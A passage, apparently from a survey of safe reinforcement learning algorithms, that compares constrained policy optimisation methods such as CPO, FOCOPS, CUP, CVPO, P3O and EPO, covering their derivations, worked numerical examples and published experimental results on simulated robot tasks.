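|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 11 / 0.81 |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 0.79 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −0.49 / 0.78 |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 0.71 | −1.3 / 0.93 | −0.19 / 0.89 |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 0.68 | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.09 / 0.79 |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 0.66 | −0.73 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.75 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 1.00 | 880 / 1.00 | 72 / 0.60 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 0.98 | −3.8 / 0.99 | 1.3 / 0.33 |

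CPO was often safe because its agent did very little. In Car Circle the agent moved back and forth near the centre, and most of CPO's updates were perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests that it spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO kept making progress on the task, but about a third of its episodes in the two Goal tasks included a violation. In Swimmer Velocity, P3O, a clipped method with a cost penalty, had more than twice SB-TRPO's average reward (110 against 49) and a lower average cost (0.22 against 0.87).

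The comparison favours SB-TRPO in some respects. Its $\beta$ was tuned over values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the other methods kept their default settings and were run with a limit that most of them were not designed for. With a limit of 15 instead, CPO's safe reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3, though its safety probability fell to 0.54. SB-TRPO is also sensitive to how advantages are estimated. The main results use plain sampled returns. With generalised advantage estimation and the same $\beta$, safe reward in Car Goal rose from 1.4 to 5.9 and safety probability fell from 0.66 to 0.40.

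All these figures describe policies at the end of training and exclude accidents during training. SB-TRPO requires only that each update reduce the cost, and is not designed to prevent every accident. If a batch contains no violations, the cost gradient is zero and SB-TRPO takes an ordinary TRPO step, even if the policy is close to danger. In Car Circle, policies that had reached nearly zero cost sometimes became unsafe again temporarily.

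## Solving for the best policy first, then fitting the network

CPO, PCPO with KL projection and SB-TRPO all multiply gradients by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $H$, which they can only approximate. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS, which avoids the matrix. FOCOPS first solves for the best action probabilities without requiring that the network can represent them, then trains the network towards them with ordinary gradients.

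### What second-order updates cost

Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of error in a CPO update: sampling noise, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method's imperfect estimate of $H^{-1}$. Only the sampling noise is unavoidable, since the other two arise because CPO solves its problem in terms of the network's parameters.

The saving in computation is less clear. In the experiments, CPO used up to ten conjugate gradient iterations for each of its two solves and up to ten line-search trials. If CPO computes $H$ on a tenth of the data, the conjugate gradient iterations take about as much computation as two passes over the batch, while FOCOPS makes up to ten passes. A clearer advantage of FOCOPS is that its code needs only gradient descent.

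Another option is to keep $H$ but approximate it with less computation. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its block of $H$ with the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its output gradients. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the full block has about 17 million entries, while the two small matrices have 8,192 in total. They can be inverted without conjugate gradients, but the approximation ignores interactions between layers.

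### The best policy in closed form

FOCOPS starts from the same problem as CPO but lets the solution be any policy, including one the network cannot represent.

This extra freedom makes the problem easier. Both surrogates are linear in the action probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them, so the problem is convex, which it generally isn't in the parameters of a neural network. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost, it also splits into a separate problem at each state:

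$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[A_R(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy is the old one reweighted, with more weight on actions that bring reward at little cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. As it approaches zero, $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on the best action, and as it grows, $\pi^*$ stays close to $\pi_k$.

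The right multipliers solve a dual problem with two unknowns,

$$\min_{\lambda,\nu\ge0}\;\; \lambda\delta + \nu(1-\gamma)z + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\log Z(s)\big],$$

where $z$ is the slack. If $\pi_k$ is feasible and the multipliers are exact, $\pi^*$ has the same worst-case bound on its violation as CPO's update. The bound says nothing about the network that FOCOPS trains to imitate $\pi^*$.

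### An example with three actions

In an example with a single state, the current policy chooses each of three actions with equal probability. Their reward advantages are $(1, 0, -1)$ and their cost advantages are $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, so the action with the highest reward also has the highest cost. The example uses $\lambda = 1$. With $\nu = 1$, the exponents are $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$ and the weights are $(1, 1.65, 0.61)$. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the probabilities in the third row.

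| $\nu$ | New probabilities | Expected $A_R$ | Expected $A_C$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.92 | (0.33, 0.49, 0.18) | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.51, 0.19) | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.27 |

At $\nu = 0$ the policy favours the first action, and the expected cost advantage rises to 0.50. At $\nu = 1$ the second action becomes the most likely, and the expected cost advantage falls slightly below zero. If the current policy is exactly at its cost limit, the best multiplier at this temperature is 0.92, which leaves the cost unchanged and still gains some reward. At $\nu = 2$ the policy gives up reward to lower a cost that was already within the limit.

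The divergences in the table are well above the usual radius of 0.01 or 0.02. With $\nu = 0$, keeping the divergence at 0.02 would require a temperature of about 4.1.

### Fitting the network

In the second step, FOCOPS adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the network's policy to $\pi^*$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives, at each state,

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A_R - \nu A_C\big)\right] + \log Z(s).$$

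The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. FOCOPS can therefore train the network without computing $Z$ or $\pi^*$, using only the probability ratios and advantages that PPO also uses.

Multiplying the formula by $-\lambda$ turns minimising the divergence into maximising the surrogate for $A_R - \nu A_C$, minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old policy. This is the PPO-Lagrangian objective with a KL penalty in place of clipping. At the start of an update, the KL penalty has zero gradient and no ratio has reached its clipping limit, so the two methods start in the same direction for the same $\nu$.

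### Setting the multipliers

Solving the dual exactly requires computing $Z(s)$, a sum or integral over all actions, at every state. Zhang and colleagues judged this impractical for large problems and replaced both multipliers with simpler rules.

They keep the temperature $\lambda$ fixed at a value found by trial, 1.5 in most experiments, but a fixed temperature does not enforce the trust region. They scale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1. If exact advantages on that scale were normally distributed, then at $\nu = 0$ the target $\pi^*$ would have a KL divergence of $1/(2\lambda^2) = 0.22$ from the old policy, well outside their radius of 0.02. In such a case the network should stop well short of $\pi^*$.

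FOCOPS limits each update in two ways. It ends the update when the average KL divergence exceeds $\delta$, and it drops any sampled state from the gradient while the divergence at that state is above $\delta$. The second rule helps because an average limit alone permits a large change at a state that the policy seldom visits. The rule is still not a hard limit. All states share the network's parameters, so other samples can keep changing the policy at a dropped state. Dropping a state also removes its KL term, which would have pulled the policy back.

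For $\nu$, FOCOPS takes one gradient step on the dual per iteration. The exact derivative is

$$(1-\gamma)z - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi^*}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues set the second term to zero because $\pi^*$ is close to $\pi_k$, whose own expected advantage is zero. They absorb the factor $1-\gamma$ into the step size, which leaves the standard Lagrangian rule with a cap on $\nu$. FOCOPS as implemented is therefore partly a Lagrangian method, with a learned multiplier $\nu$ that has a starting value, a learning rate and a lag.

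The missing term accounts for how the coming policy update will change the cost. Suppose the policy in the example is exactly at its limit and $\nu = 0$. The exact derivative is −0.50, so a gradient step would raise $\nu$ before the cost increases. With the simplified derivative, which is zero, $\nu$ stays at 0 until the violation appears in a later batch. FOCOPS also lacks CPO's line search, which could reject the new policy.

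*CAPSULE* (2026) describes FOCOPS as fairly simple to implement but still prone to instability. *CSPO* offers one remedy for first-order methods with learned multipliers. It adds to the multiplier a term proportional to the excess cost divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to the parameters. The practical version computes the excess from the surrogate cost during the update, so the correction can adjust before the agent runs the new policy.

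### The FOCOPS experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move fast under a speed limit. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, and the limit was half of what an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples. They also repeated the Circle task from the CPO experiments with an ant and a humanoid, each trained for 10 million samples. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost, both over ten runs.

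| Task | Limit | FOCOPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,830 / 102.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,291 / 98.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,612 / 152.4 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,141 / 151.5 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,953 / 81.8 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,434 / 81.3 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 4,530 / 18.6 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 471 / 18.9 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 31.9 / 25.3 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 29.7 / 24.7 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 2,486 / 81.3 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,074 / 81.7 |
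| Ant-Circle | 50 | 966 / 49.9 | 391 / 50.0 | 637 / 50.4 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1,106 / 49.9 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,025 / 50.3 |

FOCOPS earned the most reward of these three methods in every task. TRPO-Lagrangian, which the table omits, earned slightly more in HalfCheetah (1,622) but exceeded the limit there by nearly 9%. FOCOPS ended slightly over the limit in HalfCheetah and about 3% over in Swimmer, while CPO met the limit in all eight tasks. The results support using FOCOPS to earn more reward near the limit, but they do not show that it is safer than CPO.

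Some of the settings favoured FOCOPS. In the speed tasks, its trust region was twice as large as CPO's (0.02 against 0.01), and each batch held only 2,048 steps, about two full episodes. Small batches put CPO at a disadvantage because it bases its whole step on a single estimate of the slack and the cost gradient. Achiam and colleagues had used at least 50,000 steps per batch. Small batches cannot explain the Circle results, where every method used 50,000 steps per batch and FOCOPS still earned about two and a half times as much reward as CPO with the ant.

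FOCOPS assumes a feasible starting policy, but in Swimmer and Ant-Circle it didn't have one. The multiplier rose until the policy became feasible. For each robot in the speed tasks, Zhang and colleagues took the run with the highest reward among those under the cost limit and tested it on ten new random seeds. The average cost then exceeded the limit for three of the six robots, by 2% to 7%. Selecting runs this way tends to pick some whose measured cost was low by luck.

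The paper describes FOCOPS as largely insensitive to its two main settings. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 3, the average reward stayed at 70% to 73% of the unconstrained agent's, but it fell to 53% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Changing the cap on $\nu$ hardly affected the reward, with a loss of only 0.3% when there was no cap. The cost was more sensitive to the cap. With the limit set at 50% of the unconstrained agent's cost, lowering the cap from 2 to 1 raised the cost from 47% to 61% on HalfCheetah and from 51% to 62% on Swimmer. If the cap is below the multiplier that a task requires, the method cannot enforce the limit.

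### CUP: a first-order projection

CUP, by Yang and colleagues, applies first-order gradients to the two steps of PCPO. After a reward step to an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$, it solves

$$\min_\pi\; \bar D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi) + \beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)} \le d.$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the surrogate cost, computed with generalised advantage estimation, and the square-root term is a safety margin for the surrogate's error. CUP avoids PCPO's linear and quadratic approximations and uses a multiplier to move the cost limit into the objective.

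In the three-action example, suppose the reward step gives the policy in the first row of the table. If the policy was at its limit before that step, the exact projection gives $(0.33, 0.49, 0.18)$, the same policy that FOCOPS reaches at $\nu = 0.92$. The two agree partly because the second and third actions have equal costs, but the example shows that the order of the two operations need not matter much when both are exact.

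The implementation is simpler than this formulation. The reward step uses PPO's clipped objective. The projection then runs gradient descent on

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is now the parameter of the advantage estimator. (At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the fraction is about 6.) The safety margin has disappeared, and with it the link to CUP's worst-case bound.

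The multiplier $\nu$ follows the same rule as in FOCOPS, but without the cap. As in FOCOPS, the rule comes from treating the expected cost advantage of the new policy as approximately zero. This approximation ignores the cost increase from the reward step, which the projection is meant to undo. With $\nu = 0$ and a policy at its limit, the projection in the example would leave the whole rise of 0.50 in place. In the CUP experiments, $\nu$ became active only when the measured cost exceeded the limit.

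Yang and colleagues tested CUP on five robot tasks with ten runs each. CUP finished under the limit in all five and scored higher than FOCOPS in each, for example 1,744 against 1,663 in Ant and 2,026 against 1,688 in Hopper. However, the existing methods' scores differ greatly from those reported earlier. In Humanoid, with almost the same limit, FOCOPS scored 543 in this test and 4,530 in its own paper, and CPO scored 327 instead of 3,953. CUP's 1,067 was the highest score in this comparison but less than a quarter of the earlier FOCOPS result. Differences in training set-up or code evidently matter more in this task than the choice between the two algorithms.

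### Reusing old data

FOCOPS and CUP are on-policy methods, which discard each batch after the update. An off-policy method stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The agent therefore needs fewer new samples, which can also mean fewer accidents when it learns by making mistakes.

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a replay buffer with the same approach of solving first and fitting second. They derive their algorithm, CVPO, from probabilistic inference, but its target policy has the form

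$$q^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) - \nu Q_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

written here with the multipliers named as in FOCOPS. Using $Q$ instead of the advantage makes no difference at a given state, because the two differ by an amount that is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

CVPO computes both multipliers, whereas FOCOPS fixes one and learns the other. It draws states from the buffer, samples several actions at each and estimates the normalising constant from them. A standard solver then finds $\lambda$ and $\nu$ together. Liu and colleagues prove that this dual problem is convex and, under mild conditions, has a unique solution. In the three-action example, with no slack and a radius of 0.02, the solution is $\lambda \approx 2.0$ and $\nu \approx 0.96$, and the new probabilities are $(0.33, 0.41, 0.25)$. As in CPO, the multiplier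 does not depend on its earlier values, so it has no lag of its own. The method needs more computation, and the solver in the published version ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

CVPO's fitting step raises the probability that the network assigns to actions drawn from $q^*$, within a second trust region around the old policy. This minimises $D_{KL}(q^*\|\pi_\theta)$, while FOCOPS minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction can affect safety. Suppose $q^*$ steers either left or right around an obstacle, and the network can represent only a single-peaked Gaussian. Without the trust region, CVPO's objective would centre the Gaussian between the two peaks, on the obstacle, while FOCOPS's would tend to place it on one side.

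Because the fitting step does not check the cost, CVPO's worst-case bound is slightly looser than CPO's, at 1,500 instead of 1,400 for $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$. Liu and colleagues also guarantee that the next solving step has a feasible target within reach even after the worst possible fit, provided the current policy is feasible and the trust region is smaller for fitting than for solving. That target is the policy from before the bad fit. For the guarantee to hold after two bad fits in a row, a Gaussian policy needs a fitting radius below about an eighth of the solving radius. The guarantee applies to the target, not the fitted network, and assumes accurate cost estimates.

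The limit also changes meaning slightly. CVPO restricts the average remaining cost over states in the buffer, so it converts the episode limit into a per-state limit by assuming costs are equally likely at every step. For a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the converted limit is 2.5. Costs near the start of an episode count for less because few states come before them. The buffer also contains states that older policies visited but the current one may not.

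Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five navigation tasks adapted from Safety Gym, with shorter episodes and fixed obstacle layouts. They report that it reached the same reward as on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations. Reusing data probably accounts for much of this gap, since the on-policy methods needed far more samples. But data reuse does not explain why CVPO also stayed closer to the limit at the end of training. Off-policy Lagrangian methods used the same replay buffer, along with the improved multiplier rule of Stooke and colleagues, and still broke the limit more often than the on-policy methods did. The fitting step's trust region also helped. Without it, CVPO failed to meet the limit in one task and earned less reward in two others.

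## Clipped objectives with exact penalties

FOCOPS and CUP avoid the Fisher matrix, but both rely on a learned multiplier that lags behind the cost. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix the weight on the cost in advance and apply it only to cost above the limit. Their algorithm, P3O, needs a single loss function and ordinary gradient steps. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of new to old probability of an action, $\bar\rho = \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)$ its clipped value and $z$ the slack. Each update maximises

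$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A_R,\, \bar\rho A_R)\big] \;-\; \kappa\,\max\Big(0,\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\rho A_C,\, \bar\rho A_C)\big] - (1-\gamma)z\Big).$$

The first term is PPO's objective. The second is a fixed weight $\kappa$ times the predicted excess cost, scaled to a per-step average. The penalty is zero while the cost predicted from the whole batch is within the limit, so P3O is then identical to PPO. When the predicted cost exceeds the limit, P3O follows the same kind of gradient as PPO-Lagrangian with its multiplier fixed at $\kappa$.

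### Why a finite weight can be enough

A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. In a one-variable example, let the reward be $4x - x^2$ and the cost $x$, with a cost limit of 1. The best choice is $x = 2$ without the limit and $x = 1$ with it. At $x = 1$ the reward still rises at a rate of 2 per unit of cost, so the true multiplier is 2.

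Above the limit, the penalised objective has slope $4 - 2x - \kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the slope at the limit is positive and the solution is 1.5. With any $\kappa$ of 2 or more, the slope is negative everywhere above the limit and the solution is exactly 1. A quadratic penalty, $\kappa\max(0, x-1)^2$, has zero slope at the limit, so the penalised objective keeps the reward's slope of 2 there. Its solution is $1 + 1/(1+\kappa)$, which is above 1 for every finite $\kappa$.

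| Weight $\kappa$ | Solution with $\kappa\max(0, x-1)$ | Solution with $\kappa\max(0, x-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues generalises the first column of solutions: if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest true multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. For one cost, write $f$ for the reward, $c$ for the excess cost, $x^*$ for the constrained optimum and $\lambda^*$ for its multiplier. Then for every $x$

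$$f(x) - \kappa\max(0, c(x)) \;\le\; f(x) - \lambda^* c(x) \;\le\; f(x^*) - \lambda^* c(x^*) \;=\; f(x^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\kappa \ge \lambda^* \ge 0$. The second holds if $x^*$ maximises the Lagrangian, and the equality holds because either the multiplier or the excess is zero at the optimum.

The P3O proof does not fully justify the second inequality, because Zhang and colleagues infer it from the first-order optimality conditions, which suffice only for convex problems. For example, if the reward is $x^2$ and $x$ can be at most 3, the multiplier at the limit is again 2, but $\kappa$ must exceed 4 for $x = 1$ to score higher than $x = 3$. Milosevic and colleagues prove a cleaner version for C3PO, their generalisation of P3O. They assume a concave reward, a convex cost and at least one point strictly inside the limit, and they require $\kappa > \lambda^*$. Equality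 is not enough in general. With a reward of $2x$ and $\kappa = 2$, every $x$ above the limit scores as well as $x = 1$. The surrogates meet the convexity conditions when the policy can take any form, but usually not as functions of a neural network's parameters.

### The two-parameter example

The required weight also changes from one update to the next. The table shows the two-parameter example solved with P3O's penalty, but with an exact trust region instead of clipping.

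| Slack before the step | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 4$ | $\kappa = 20$ | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.20, 0.98) | (0.20, 0.98) | (0.20, 0.98) |
| −0.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | (−0.24, 0.97) | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| −1.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | (−0.24, 0.97) | (−0.97, 0.23) | (−1.00, 0.00) |

At a slack of 0.2 the true multiplier is 2.18, so $\kappa = 4$ reproduces CPO's step. At a slack of −0.5 the multiplier is 5.31, and the same weight leaves the policy 0.26 over the limit. At −1.5 no step inside the trust region is feasible. P3O still uses the same loss there, and with $\kappa = 20$ its step nearly matches CPO's recovery step. P3O can therefore start from an infeasible policy without a separate recovery procedure.

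P3O also shares CPO's weaknesses. The cost does not affect its updates until one is predicted to cross the limit, and it leaves no margin for errors in the surrogate.

### Clipping the cost

The reward term takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, and the cost term takes the larger, so both are pessimistic. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action has a cost advantage of +2. If the action becomes 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped value is 3 and the clipped value is 2.4. The cost term uses 3, so it includes the full increase in cost and its gradient still favors making the action less likely. If the action becomes half as likely, the values are 1 and 1.6. The cost term uses 1.6, its value at a ratio of 0.8, so reductions beyond that ratio don't lower it further.

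Taking the minimum for the cost would reverse this. The costly action at a ratio of 1.5 would contribute a constant 2.4, so there would be no gradient to make it less likely. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) has the minimum in the cost term of its own method, EPO, which is probably a misprint.

The maximum is never below the unclipped value, so if the clipped cost is within the limit, the ordinary surrogate cost is too. However, as in PPO, clipping does not keep the ratios themselves between 0.8 and 1.2. Like FOCOPS, P3O therefore also ends an update when the average KL divergence exceeds a threshold (0.01), but it checks this after taking the step that crosses the threshold. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could reach 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest expected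 cost advantage of $\epsilon = 1$, the error bound then allows the surrogate cost to be wrong by up to 1,980.

Clipping also weakens the exactness guarantee, because the theorem covers the unclipped objective. When a policy far exceeds the cost limit, the clipped loss may have no gradient for the actions that would reduce the cost further. The next batch resets the probability ratios to 1, so recovery continues over several updates.

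### The P3O experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods on two tasks of the kind used to test CPO, Circle with an ant and Gather with a point mass. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives average reward, then average cost.

| Task | Limit | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 50 | 253.9 / 46.2 | 214.5 / 57.7 | 189.8 / 27.7 | 232.1 / 34.5 |
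| Point-Gather | 0.5 | 4.57 / 0.51 | 3.11 / 0.73 | 3.49 / 0.48 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward in both tasks. In Ant-Circle, part of its lead over PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS comes from using more of the permitted cost, since both finished far below the limit. This does not explain its lead over FOCOPS in Point-Gather, where FOCOPS had the same average cost and about two-thirds of the reward. The reward in this version of Gather already subtracts 1 for each bomb, which makes the task easier for every method.

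One navigation task had two cost limits, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When P3O's loss included only one of the costs, it met that cost's limit but exceeded the other. With both penalties in the loss, it met both limits. A second cost adds one term to P3O's loss, but it enlarges the dual problem that CPO has to solve.

### The price of a large weight

*CSPO* raises the main objection to a very large $\kappa$, which is that it also multiplies the errors in the estimated cost gradient. A very large $\kappa$ otherwise seems safe, because nobody knows the true multiplier in advance. In the two-parameter example, suppose sampling noise changes the cost gradient from its true value of $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.1)$. While the penalty is active, the combined gradient for the second parameter falls from 4 to 3.6 at $\kappa = 4$, to 2 at $\kappa = 20$, and to 0 at $\kappa = 40$, where the error cancels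 the reward gradient for that parameter.

A large penalty weight causes large oscillations even without noise. In the one-variable problem with $\kappa = 20$, plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 rises to just above the limit, and the penalty then pushes it back to about 0.83. It takes eight steps to cross the limit again. With $\kappa = 3$, the same procedure stays within about 0.03 of the limit.

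Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. Their second theorem gives a bound of order $\kappa m\sqrt\delta$ on the error from using the old policy's states, where $m$ is the number of costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$, one cost and expected advantages of at most 1, the full bound is 294 at $\kappa = 20$ and 28 at $\kappa = 1$.

P3O sets the penalty weight $\kappa$ in one of two ways. The first starts each update with a small $\kappa$ and multiplies it by a constant factor after every gradient step, up to a cap. The second rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so that one weight suits many tasks. With the second method, "Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" uses $\kappa = 20$ throughout, and it reports stable results over a wide range of weights.

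These replies make $\kappa$ easier to choose, but they don't remove the amplification. As in CPO, the predicted change in cost must also stay in the same units as the slack, so an algorithm that rescales one must divide both by the same number. The stability tests are reassuring for the tasks tried, but Milosevic and colleagues later found P3O overcautious in a navigation task, where it earned a reward of 5.7 and CPO earned 20.4.

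### Smoothing the corner

The penalty $\max(0, x)$ has a corner at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, replace it with the softplus function,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which is smooth and already slightly positive below the limit. Their aim is to discourage the policy before it crosses, and so to reduce oscillation. A larger $\beta$ brings the function closer to the original corner.

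Smoothing the penalty with a softplus makes it inexact, because it removes the corner that lets one weight work for a whole range of multipliers. The softplus has a slope of ½ at the limit, so it balances the reward there only if the weight is twice the true multiplier. A smaller weight violates the limit, and a larger one leaves an unused margin. In the one-variable problem with $\beta = 10$, weights of 3, 10 and 100 give solutions of 1.05, 0.88 and 0.64. Some margin is useful when the surrogate is unreliable, but its size here depends on the unknown multiplier, not on the surrogate's error.

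Dey and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum exceeds the penalised one by at most $m\ln 2/\beta$, and conclude that the two coincide as $\beta$ grows. But the bound does not limit how far the penalised optimum can exceed the constrained one. With a weight of 1, the penalised optimum in the example approaches 3.25 as $\beta$ grows, while the constrained optimum is 3. The penalised optimum is higher because its solution violates the constraint.

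The weight in P2BPO is meant to adapt, but it follows the ordinary Lagrangian update rule, so it lags as a learned multiplier does. The final objective printed by Dey and colleagues also omits the weight. Milosevic and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the very high costs they measured with P2BPO, which reached 125 in one task with a limit of 25.

Dey and colleagues' results were much better. They trained nine methods on eight tasks for 15 million steps with three seeds, then tested each policy for 128 episodes. In seven tasks, P2BPO earned the most reward of the methods that kept their cost within the limit of 25. In the eighth, its cost was 27. Some of the wins are weak evidence about safety. Every method had a cost of zero in the humanoid task, and P2BPO beat PPO-Lagrangian by only 992 to 983 with the ant.

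*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a different smooth function in its algorithm, IP3O. Above the limit, the function equals the excess $x$. Below the limit, it is $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$, which gives a small bonus for staying safe that levels off at $\alpha$. The paper states a theorem that the penalty is exact for any weight at least as large as the multiplier, but the one-variable problem contradicts this. With a weight of 10 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the solution is 0.42 instead of 1.

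### EPO: a penalty that grows with the violation

Gao and colleagues criticise P3O for pushing equally hard however large the violation is. EPO's penalty combines a linear and a quadratic part,

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\alpha F^+ + (1-\alpha)(F^+)^2\Big), \qquad F^+ = \max(0, F),$$

where $F$ is the excess cost after normalisation. The linear part dominates near the limit, with $\alpha = 1$ for $F$ up to ½. Between ½ and 1 the two parts have equal weight, and beyond 1 only the quadratic part remains. Before the factor $1/\mu$, the slope is therefore 1 close to the limit, between 1 and 1.5 in the middle range, and above 2 for large violations.

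This penalty comes from a component that Gao and colleagues call a penalty metric network. It contains two small value networks, one trained to predict the excess cost and the other its square. These predictions depend on the training data, but the thresholds and the three values of $\alpha$ are fixed by hand.

Near the limit, where $\alpha = 1$, EPO has the same exactness guarantee as P3O, provided that $1/\mu$ exceeds the true multiplier. The practical version, which replaces $F^+$ with the softplus $\ln(1+e^F)$ and multiplies the weight by $e^F$, loses this guarantee. In the one-variable problem, with $\alpha = 1$ and $1/\mu = 10$, its solution drops to 0.62, which is below the limit. Lowering $\mu$ further, as the algorithm prescribes, moves the solution even lower.

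Gao and colleagues tested EPO on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. They report that EPO recovered from infeasible starting policies faster than P3O or PPO-Lagrangian, and trained in less than half the time CPO took. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than EPO with two of the running robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but its cost oscillated widely. In a separate test on one navigation task, the combined penalty did better than either part alone, and the smooth version trained more steadily than the one with a corner.

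The steadier training seems to leave part of the allowed cost unused. *CSPO* tested EPO with the same limit of 25 and reports a final cost between 11 and 14 in four of five running tasks.

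## Log-barrier penalties

P3O's penalty is zero until the predicted cost passes the limit. A log barrier acts earlier because it adds a term to the objective that is proportional to the logarithm of the slack. This term falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, so the policy gives up a little reward to stay some distance inside the limit.

### Interior-point methods and the central path

The idea comes from interior-point methods, a standard family of algorithms for constrained optimisation. To maximise $f(x)$ under $m$ limits with slacks $z_i(x)$, such a method maximises

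$$f(x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^m \log z_i(x)$$

over the points where every slack is positive. A large $t$ makes the barrier almost flat except very close to a limit. The method solves the problem for a small $t$, raises $t$, and solves again from the previous solution. The solutions trace a curve called the central path, which runs through the interior of the permitted set and reaches the constrained optimum as the weight $1/t$ falls to zero.

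The table shows this path for the one-variable problem used for exact penalties, with reward $4x - x^2$, cost $x$ and a limit of 1. The constrained optimum is $x = 1$, where the true multiplier is 2.

| $t$ | Solution | Slack $z$ | Reward lost | $1/t$ | $1/(tz)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 1 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.2 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
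| 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

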